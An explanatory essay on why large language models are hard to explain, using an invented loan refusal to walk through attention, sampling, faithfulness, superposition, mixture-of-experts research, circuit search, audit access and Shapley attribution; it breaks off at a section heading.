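# Why large language models are hard to explain, and what that means for detecting bias and complying with the law

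## What it means to explain a language model's decision

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates text to follow it, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and organisations use the same models to summarise, sort and assess documents. A model's output depends on its parameters (or weights), numbers that an automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets during training. Models have billions of parameters, the largest have trillions, and even the engineers who built a model often cannot tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to work out how such systems produce their outputs.

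The gap matters most when the output affects somebody's life. In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her application lists an income of $52,000 a year, a debt-to-income ratio of 41 percent (the share of her income that goes to debt payments), two missed payments, and volunteer work at a place of worship. A loan officer gives the text to a language model and asks for a recommendation with a reason. The model's output begins with "Refuse", followed by a sentence that cites the debt-to-income ratio and the missed payments. The bank turns her down, and she asks why. Whether the model's sentence answers that question depends on how the model produced it and on who is asking.

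### From text to answer

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the application into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The pieces need not mean anything on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291.

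The model then looks up a vector for each token number. This vector is a long list of numbers that training has shaped to represent the token's possible meanings. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with parameters to produce new numbers called activations. The parameters are the same for every loan application, but the activations differ each time.

Context comes in through an operation called attention. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate it with the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" stands earlier in the text. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the formula:

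$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V contain each token's query, key and value, three vectors that the model computes by multiplying the token's vector by three matrices of parameters; d is the number of entries in a query. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. In the loan application, the vector at "payments" can then include the information that there were two payments and that the applicant missed them.

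After the last layer the model computes a score s(w) for every token w in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A lecture on the subject, the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, includes an adjustable setting in the conversion, the temperature T:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Suppose that when the recommendation is due, "Refuse" scores 2, "Approve" scores 1, and no other token has a real chance. The probability of "Refuse" is then 73 percent at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. The software around the model may always take the most likely token, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from a shortlist of the most likely. With random draws at a temperature of 1, the bank could submit the same application a hundred times and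 get about 27 approvals. An explanation of a refusal would then have to include chance as well as the reasons the scores were 2 and 1.

The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text, then runs the computation again for the next one. So it wrote the word "Refuse" before it computed any of the sentence that gives the reasons.

Training sets the parameters, and no one has to write a rule about loans at any stage. An algorithm has the model predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Developers then train the model further on examples of how to follow instructions and on answers that human raters preferred. They also train many recent models to produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before or alongside the answer.

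Keller and Eisenmann point out that people understand the hardware well, that the software specifies every matrix multiplication, and that the developers chose the training objective. Yet models show capabilities that nobody predicted from this knowledge, and the purpose of an individual parameter is hard to determine. Someone with the parameters could in principle redo the loan calculation on paper. At one multiplication a second, this would take about three thousand years per token for a model that applies a hundred billion parameters to each token. The person would end up with the number 0.73 and still not know why the model produced it.

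### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They applied their scheme to a loan application, among other cases. It distinguishes the counter staff who operate the system, the senior staff who decide what the bank does with its output, the applicant, the earlier customers whose data trained the system, and the regulators and ombudsmen who may examine it. Someone in each of these five groups might plausibly ask why the applicant above was refused.

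| Who asks | What the question amounts to | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | What in the computation produced "Refuse"? | A cause, precise enough to act on |
| Auditor | Do similar applicants get the same result? | A pattern across many cases |
| Regulator | Did the bank have lawful grounds? | A legal reason, with records behind it |
| Loan officer | Is this recommendation sound enough to follow? | Grounds to check against the file |
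| Applicant | Why me, and what can I do about it? | Reasons she can dispute or change |

An answer that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another. Suppose the developer establishes that the mention of the place of worship tipped the scores. This identifies a cause of the refusal, but it doesn't tell the auditor whether the same thing happens in other files. Now suppose the bank also has a written policy of refusing anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 40 percent, and this applicant's ratio does. The policy justifies the refusal even though it didn't cause it, and a regulator who sees only the policy won't find out what did. Justifying a decision is different from explaining how it came about, and much confusion about "explainable" models comes from treating the two as the same.

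The five also differ in what they can use. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field in which the model operates, and rate bankers and doctors the reverse. They place auditors in the middle on both. Patients and customers rate low on both, although the decision is about them. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability research, found that people who do not develop language technology care less about a model's internal components than those who do.

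Some of the needs conflict. A regulator wants rigorous documentation, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this may be at odds with the simplicity users look for. The applicant may want to know what she would have to change to get a better risk score, but Tomsett and colleagues observe that the lender may fear giving her this information, because an applicant who understands the system well can game it. If she contests the refusal, giving her everything may not help her much. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out that even an injured party's lawyer may be unable to audit the system or understand raw audit data.

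People also move between roles. A loan officer who suspects a pattern in the decisions, for example, temporarily acts as an auditor. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people switched between perspectives and sometimes took that of a role they didn't hold.

### One answer or the whole model

The applicant wants an explanation of one output, which researchers call a local explanation, while the auditor wants a global explanation of how the model behaves in general.

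Atakishiyev and colleagues define the local kind mathematically. Let f be the model and x the application. A local explanation is a simpler function g, one that a person can follow, that behaves like f for inputs close to x. To find it, one looks for the g that minimises

$$L(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

where L measures how far g departs from f in the neighbourhood N_x of the application, Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The formula makes a compromise explicit that is there in any explanation, including one in plain words: raising λ gives a simpler story and, as a rule, a worse match with the model. It also limits what the story covers. "Above a ratio of 40 percent, refusal becomes likely" may hold for applications much like this one and fail for a self-employed applicant with a large deposit.

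We can't simply infer a model's general behaviour from single cases, or the other way round. We could explain this refusal correctly without knowing whether the model treats religious volunteers worse overall. Even if we found that it does, over ten thousand applications, we still wouldn't know whether it did so here. Hoffman's interviewees wanted both kinds of explanation, ideally with the general one referring to particular cases.

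Atakishiyev and colleagues use "global explanation" almost as a synonym for analyzing the model's internal workings. Dhar and colleagues keep the two ideas separate, which is better. An auditor can establish a pattern over ten thousand applications with black-box access, which only lets her send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets a researcher inspect parameters and activations, but he may use it to study a single prompt.

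### Faithful and plausible explanations

A loan officer would find the model's explanation, which cited the debt-to-income ratio and the missed payments, entirely reasonable. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. It is faithful only if it names what actually caused the output, and readers cannot tell that from the wording.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard treatment of the distinction between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which describe the model's real reasoning. It gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made the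 judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people do their work does not establish faithfulness either. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

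What remains is indirect testing, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers use:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different accounts of two models that decide alike.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The explanation of the refusal should not change because somebody rewords the application slightly and gets the same result.
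- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then erase the parts that supposedly mattered most and see whether the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg presented these as the field's working assumptions and left their merits for others to debate. The loan case gives reasons to doubt them. Two loan officers can refuse the same ten people for different reasons, and presumably two models can too. Two missed payments may count for little at a debt-to-income ratio of 20 percent and for a lot at 41 percent, in which case the two factors do not contribute independently. And any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation, so a critic will always find an input where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a particular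 model, task and set of inputs. That seems right, but it has not produced an agreed way to measure faithfulness. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

The distinction matters more for language models than it did for older systems, because language models produce fluent explanations on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training makes these explanations plausible by default. A model that has learned to write as people do, and in ways they like, will follow "Refuse" with the kind of sentence that loan officers write after refusals. That sentence would read the same whether or not it accurately described how the model reached its decision.

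### Three forms of opacity

People who complain that a model is opaque may be describing quite different obstacles. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three. The paper predates today's language models and discusses systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, but its distinctions apply to language models with little difficulty.

One obstacle is that a company or a state may deliberately keep secret how its model works. The bank in the loan case may rent its model from a supplier that does not release the parameters. Outsiders can then only test the model by giving it inputs. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) described this limitation for most of the powerful models of its day. In principle this obstacle is simple to remove, because a contract or a law can compel disclosure.

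Another obstacle is a lack of technical skill. Even if the supplier published everything, the applicant and the loan officer would not understand the code and tables of numbers. Education helps, and so does an expert working on their behalf.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself and its scale. An expert who has the parameters and knows how to read them still cannot say why the model recommended refusal. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which discusses the same problem in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch" because the procedure optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, while people reason with a few meaningful factors. A language model has no parameter for "missed payments" that the expert could look up, and the same activations can represent several concepts, which researchers call superposition.

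*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently, into "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and whether that would still be true given new methods or additional data. Deep opacity raises a privacy concern that Burrell's three forms do not obviously cover. For example, the line about the place of worship might one day reveal more about the applicant than anyone at the bank intended to collect.

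Burrell's version is more useful, though, for explaining why a model gave a certain answer, because it shows which remedy fits which complaint. A supplier that blames the inherent complexity of machine learning when it has declined to release its parameters is presenting the first obstacle as the third. It is also a mistake to expect publication to produce an explanation, and Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise similar doubts in their critique of transparency. In the loan case, all three obstacles can be present at once, and ending the supplier's secrecy would give the applicant several hundred billion numbers but still no reason for the decision.

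## Why large models are opaque, and what size adds

Suppose the bank's supplier gives an expert full access to the model, and she examines its parameters to find out why it recommended refusing the loan. The model's size, which people usually blame, is only part of the reason she will fail. Much of what stops her would also stop her in a network thousands of times smaller.

### Training leaves no rules to read

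In an older credit-scoring program, a programmer might have written a line that subtracts twenty points when the debt-to-income ratio exceeds 40 percent. An expert who found the line could ask why it subtracts twenty, and someone would once have known the reason. A trained language model contains no such line. Its parameters start as random numbers, and after each piece of text the training algorithm adjusts each one slightly up or down, whichever would have made the correct next token more likely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that its models were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens of text.

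The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters only to improve its predictions. Many arrangements of parameters would predict about equally well, and nothing in the algorithm favours one that a person could understand.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, adopts the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between opacity of training and opacity of representation. Opacity of training comes from how developers prepare the data and tune the procedure, and better records would often reduce it. Opacity of representation comes from how a network stores what it has learned in its parameters and activations. Researchers have built networks whose insides are easier to read, though with trade-offs, so Herrera goes too far in calling this second kind irreducible. But records alone won't remove it, because even a complete record of training doesn't describe what any parameter does.

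None of this depends on size. A network with ten parameters also has no written rules, although a patient person could work out what it computes.

### Features that share the same numbers

The expert might watch the activations instead of the parameters, hoping to find a number that goes up when an application mentions missed payments. Usually no single number does only that, because many neurons, the units that compute activations, respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

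A layer with only two activations shows how it works, because its state is a point on a sheet of paper. To store two features, the layer can give each its own axis. To store three, it can point them 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{missed payment} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{place of worship} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{self-employed} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. If the text mentions only a missed payment, the activations are (1, 0) and the three checks give 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks turn negative results into zero, which gives the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0, so two numbers represent three features without error here.

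Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If an applicant has missed a payment and volunteers at a place of worship, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features register at half strength. If all three features occur, they cancel out and nothing registers. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely coincide, which is true of most concepts in most text, but it makes the layer hard to read. Someone who sees that the first activation is −0.5 can't tell from that number whether the applicant volunteers at a place of worship or is self-employed.

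Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the room for extra features grows very quickly. In d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. But suppose the network tolerates a small overlap ε between any two directions of length one, where the overlap is the result of the check described above. Pick directions at random by setting each entry to plus or minus 1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε to 2e^(−dε²/2). Since m directions form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the expected number of bad pairs stays below one if

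$$m \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

and in that case some choice of m directions has no bad pairs at all. With ε = 0.1, which allows angles within about six degrees of a right angle, the formula guarantees 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and 485 million in 8,000. Doubling the width squares the number.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, construct directions from patterns of plus and minus signs rather than choosing them at random. This guarantees that no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the model's width. For their larger model, that limit is about 0.045.

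A model can't use all this room, because small overlaps add up when many features are active. Mack and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a layer of width d can compute with roughly d² features at most, which is still 64 million for a width of 8,000. They also cite reports of as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A wider model has room for more features that somebody has to identify, so this obstacle does grow with size. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are the main tool for identifying features.

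### Following a trillion parameters

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Looking at every parameter, at one a second, would take about 51,000 years for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 89,000 years for Kimi K3.

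| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Time to look at each one once | 50,700 years | 88,700 years |
| Parameters in use per token | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Time to look at those | 1,550 years | 3,300 years |

If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its recommendation, the last row applies 2,000 times over.

No one can inspect this many parameters by hand, but a computer can read a trillion numbers in minutes. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule, because they have a short, accurate description of the gas. Experts lack such a description of a large language model, and the parameter count doesn't show whether one exists.

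### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only 3 percent of its parameters for a given token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same large block of neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

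$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where x is the token's vector, T is the set of chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight that the router gives it. Kimi K3 picks 16 experts out of 896.

If one part of the network dealt with credit and another with religion, a record of which parts ran would already give our expert a crude explanation. In 2026, researchers tested whether the parts specialize in this way and got results that look contradictory.

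The most encouraging results come from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). The researchers tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, mostly to do with grammar, code and text types, from a handful of neurons in 12 models. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough. Dense models needed more, and the gap was widest where the router chose the smallest share of experts. However, the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from every layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from every expert, which gave those models many more chances to produce a good neuron.

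Herbst and colleagues then had a language model write one-sentence labels for whole experts, including an expert that closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. A second model used each label to sort 20 passages into those that had activated the expert and those that had not. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) dispute that reading. For each expert in two models, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted those features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one subject, all 20 of its features would be in one cluster. On average, each expert's features fell into about 11 clusters, compared with 17 for a random assignment. One expert responded to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

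Much of the disagreement over scores comes from differences between the tests. Half of Herbst's passages were positive, so a judge that always answered "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15 percent positive, so the same judge would score 0.26, and they counted a passage only if its context fitted the label. Under these conditions, Herbst's method scored 0.38 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on the smaller OLMoE. Their own method, which describes an expert as a list of separate features, scored 0.49 and 0.60 respectively. The stricter test is closer to what an auditor needs, since most tokens don't go to a given expert.

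In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked which experts contribute most to each feature, regardless of why the router chose them. In three layers of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, one or two experts dominated between 85 and 93 percent of about a million features, and most pairs of experts shared almost no features. In the layer they labelled, 87 percent of one expert's sampled features fitted the theme of Java programming, compared with 2 percent for the other experts. But another expert's features covered both algorithms and exercise for muscles and joints.

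A layer's output may be harder to interpret than its individual experts. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models. They had a language model describe each entry of a layer's output, then checked whether the description fitted new passages better than descriptions of other entries did. Standard mixture-of-experts models scored 0.27 and dense ones 0.38. The mixture-of-experts models probably scored lower because the layer adds the experts' outputs together, as the formula above shows, so even experts that are easy to interpret on their own contribute to the same entries. When the researchers gave every expert its own entry, the score rose to 0.52.

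These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an expert can contain clean neurons and dominate its own set of features while still serving several unrelated subjects. Designs that aim for clarity don't fully avoid this problem. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes one in which only 15 percent of experts are single-concept specialists. In the loan example, a list of the experts that ran would narrow the search for a reason but wouldn't supply one. The list would also be hard to interpret, since choosing 8 experts out of 128, as Qwen3-30B-A3B does, allows 1.4 trillion combinations in every layer. All three studies of existing models examined models far smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Herbst and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to the largest models but lacked the computing power to check.

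### Searching for the part responsible

The expert may not need to study the whole model. If a small group of neurons was enough to produce "Refuse", she could study only that group. Researchers call such a group a circuit, and they generally want the smallest one that still behaves like the full model, though "smallest" is hard to define.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why with a toy network that has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Component 1 passes on y. Components 2 and 3 both pass on x. Components 4 and 5 both give 1 if x and y differ, and component 6 always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output always equals y. Several circuits reproduce it:

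- Components 1 to 5 work, and removing component 1 breaks them. Hadad and colleagues call this quasi-minimal, because at least one part is indispensable, though others may be useless.
- Components 1, 2 and 3 work, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Yet removing 2 and 3 together does no harm. This circuit is locally minimal.
- Components 2 and 4 work, and neither works alone. This is subset-minimal.
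- Component 1 works by itself, and no circuit could be smaller. This is cardinally minimal.

The last two circuits share no components, and both match the network perfectly. A researcher who found either one could sincerely present it as the explanation.

Trying every subset is easy with six components, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a search needs some shortcut. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that a good general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Finding a circuit below a given size that matches the network on just one input is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and none exists unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Requiring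 the circuit to match on every input makes the problem harder still. The search remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is enough, at least in the five senses of "approximate" that they examined.

The proofs concern only the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs also cover only multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that form one component of language models. In practice, engineers solve many NP-complete problems with good software. The theorems also don't rule out explanations that don't require finding a minimal circuit, such as those found by changing one line of the application and running it again.

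Some weaker questions about circuits are also tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit that matches the model on one input can be found quickly. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular search methods get interesting results because they are solving this problem, which would explain why the circuits these methods find often contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs.

Finding a minimal circuit takes more tests in a larger network. In a network of a million components, the quickest method Hadad and colleagues describe needs around 20 tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit, but reaching a locally minimal one can take about a trillion. Each test means running the model at least once. They also developed methods that prove a circuit matches the network across a continuous range of inputs, whereas most methods only check examples. So far they have demonstrated these methods on the kind of image-recognition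 networks that verification researchers use as standard tests.

### Is size the cause?

Small networks are opaque too, so size is not what causes opacity. The dense models that Mankash and colleagues trained have 104 million parameters, about one fifteen-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and they already spread concepts across many numbers. The evidence is that a sparse autoencoder trained on the same outputs raised the readability score from 0.38 to 0.49. Adolfi and colleagues proved a related hardness result for networks with a single hidden layer. They studied the problem of finding the fewest parts of an input that are enough to determine the output, which is close to what the loan applicant wants to know.

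Networks of the same size can also differ a good deal in how interpretable their neurons are. Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with the dense model OLMo-7B, which both have about seven billion parameters, and found that single neurons in OLMoE were much better at picking out concepts. They concluded that OLMoE's sparse routing mattered more than the number of parameters.

Large models are also opaque partly because models designed to be easier to interpret cost more to train. Mack and colleagues built a language model that passes its activations through a short list of features at each layer, so that later layers can use only what is on the list. They estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, it costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of the same ability. They cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for another approach, which removes most of the connections in the network.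 A developer already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training would be reluctant to accept either increase.

Buyers will not push developers towards small models either. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between parameter count and score across nine models with public parameters. A bank that chose a small model in the hope of understanding it would probably get worse answers, and might still not understand the model. Size is not the only factor, since further training raised the score of Kimi K3's successor by 3.5 points without changing the number of parameters.

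Large models can also help explain other models. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 features for each of 128 experts. At one a minute, a person would need about two working years to label that many, for just one of the model's 48 layers. Lasy and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to explain OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a second model to grade the explanations. In a small check, people agreed with the grader about as often as they agreed with one another. This approach makes it possible to label hundreds of thousands of features, but it relies on one opaque model to describe another, and a label that sounds right is the kind of plausible explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Herbst and colleagues advise treating such labels as tentative until someone has tested what happens when the expert is switched off.

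There is some direct evidence that larger models are harder to explain. Lasy and colleagues' method did worse on gpt-oss-20b than on OLMoE, which is about a third of the size, and they suggest this is because the smaller model's routing is simpler. But their sparse autoencoders also fitted the smaller model better, and two models are too few to separate the two explanations. Training and superposition make a network opaque, and size seems to compound the problem by increasing the number of features to identify and the computation every search needs.

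### What developers keep secret

All the research above depended on models that outsiders can download. Outsiders don't even know the size of many of the strongest models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 as having a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active, but lists the size of Anthropic's Claude models as "Unknown".

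A model remains partly opaque even when its parameters are published, because they don't show what data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Zhuo and colleagues found that computing and mathematics occupied 48 of the 128 experts in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and suspected that this reflected the mix of training data. They couldn't check, because the developer, Alibaba, hasn't disclosed the mix.

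The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Since companies that build similar products under similar laws disclose such different amounts, technical necessity can't explain most of the secrecy. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's parameters, data and training code together.

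### What auditors can check

An auditor can work without the model being fully public, as long as she has enough access herself. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues distinguished several kinds of access, which would let the auditor of the bank's model do quite different things.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do in the loan case |
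| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Delete the line about the place of worship and compare the recommendations |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Notice that the deletion lowers the probability of "Refuse" even though the recommendation stays the same |
| White-box | Parameters and activations, with freedom to alter them | Suppress a feature for religion and see whether the recommendation changes |
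| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, internal test results | Find out whether the developer trained the model on past loan decisions |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the rest. An auditor could have the documents without the parameters, or the reverse.

An auditor with black-box access can show that a model treats two applicants differently, but it is much harder to show that the model never does so. An application with 30 yes-or-no details can take more than a billion forms, and the auditor will test only a tiny fraction of them. Suppliers also wrap their models in other software, such as input and output filters, and she can't tell which component produced a result. Nor can she be certain that the supplier is still running the version she tested.

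Suppliers object that their parameters are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues answered that an auditor can run analyses on the supplier's own computers, remotely or in a secure room, without taking a copy, and with legal penalties for leaks. That seems workable, since banks and tax authorities already examine confidential records in similar ways.

White-box access can be useful even if nobody can read what is inside the model, because many white-box methods don't require auditors to understand the parameters. An auditor can train the model a little further to check whether earlier training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. She can also calculate how sensitive the model's score for "Refuse" is to each word of the application.

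## Scoring how much each part of the input mattered

Attribution means scoring each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For example, an auditor might work out how strongly the score for "Refuse" depends on each word of the application. Most attribution methods remove or alter part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. There is no single right set of scores, because they depend on choices the auditor makes before she starts.

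### Setting up the test

She has to choose which units of the input to score. A score for a single token, such as the "41" in "41 percent", means little on its own. Whole sentences or facts usually work better for a loan application. They also require fewer runs, but their scores don't show which words inside them mattered.

She also has to decide what it means for a unit to be absent. She can delete it or overwrite it with a filler token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages over all the tokens that could have appeared there, giving more weight to those the model rates as likely. Deleting the debt ratio shows the effect of mentioning a ratio at all, while averaging over alternatives shows the effect of the ratio being 41 percent rather than something more usual. If the model tends to refuse applications that omit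 the ratio, 41 percent could appear to help an application under deletion but hurt it under averaging.

Then the auditor needs a number for the output. For a yes-or-no recommendation, she can use the probability of "Approve", which some suppliers return along with the text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) excludes the Claude and GPT-5 models because their users can't get these probabilities. With such a model, the auditor has to submit each version of the application many times and count the approvals. Estimating an approval rate of 40 percent to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 runs. She also has to do this with any model that writes a chain of thought before answering, because the probability of "Approve" then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

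### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a shortened application contains only an income, a debt ratio and a record of missed payments, and the auditor measures the approval probability for every combination of these facts.

| Facts in the application | Probability of approval |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Debt ratio | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.40 |
| Income and debt ratio | 0.55 |
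| Income and missed payments | 0.60 |
| Debt ratio and missed payments | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.40 |

The model gives a probability of 0.50 with no facts and 0.40 with all three, so the auditor has to explain a fall of 0.10. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each fact in turn from the full application. It gives scores of +0.20 for income, −0.20 for the debt ratio and −0.15 for the missed payments. These add up to −0.15 rather than −0.10 because the effect of each fact depends on which others are present.

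The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a fact i out of n facts, with v(S) as the approval probability when the application contains the set of facts S, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all the facts. In words, add the facts one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that fact i makes when it arrives. Three facts have six orders. Income comes first in two of them and last in two, so those cases each get a weight of 1/3, and the two cases in between get 1/6 each.

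| Fact | Added first (1/3) | Added second (1/6 each) | Added last (1/3) | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | +0.20 | +0.25 after debt ratio, +0.20 after missed payments | +0.20 | +0.208 |
| Debt ratio | −0.20 | −0.15 after income, −0.20 after missed payments | −0.20 | −0.192 |
| Missed payments | −0.10 | −0.10 after income, −0.10 after debt ratio | −0.15 | −0.117 |

Now the values add up to −0.10. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) lists this among the method's attractive properties. Two facts that always make the same difference also get the same value, and a fact that never makes a difference gets zero. The Shapley value is the only formula that has all three properties and also meets a technical condition about adding games together.

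Deleting the missed payments from the full application raises approval by 0.15, from 0.40 to 0.55, so the value of −0.117 should not be read as the effect of removing them. Leave-one-out may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what counted against her in the application she actually sent.

### Cheaper methods and what they assume

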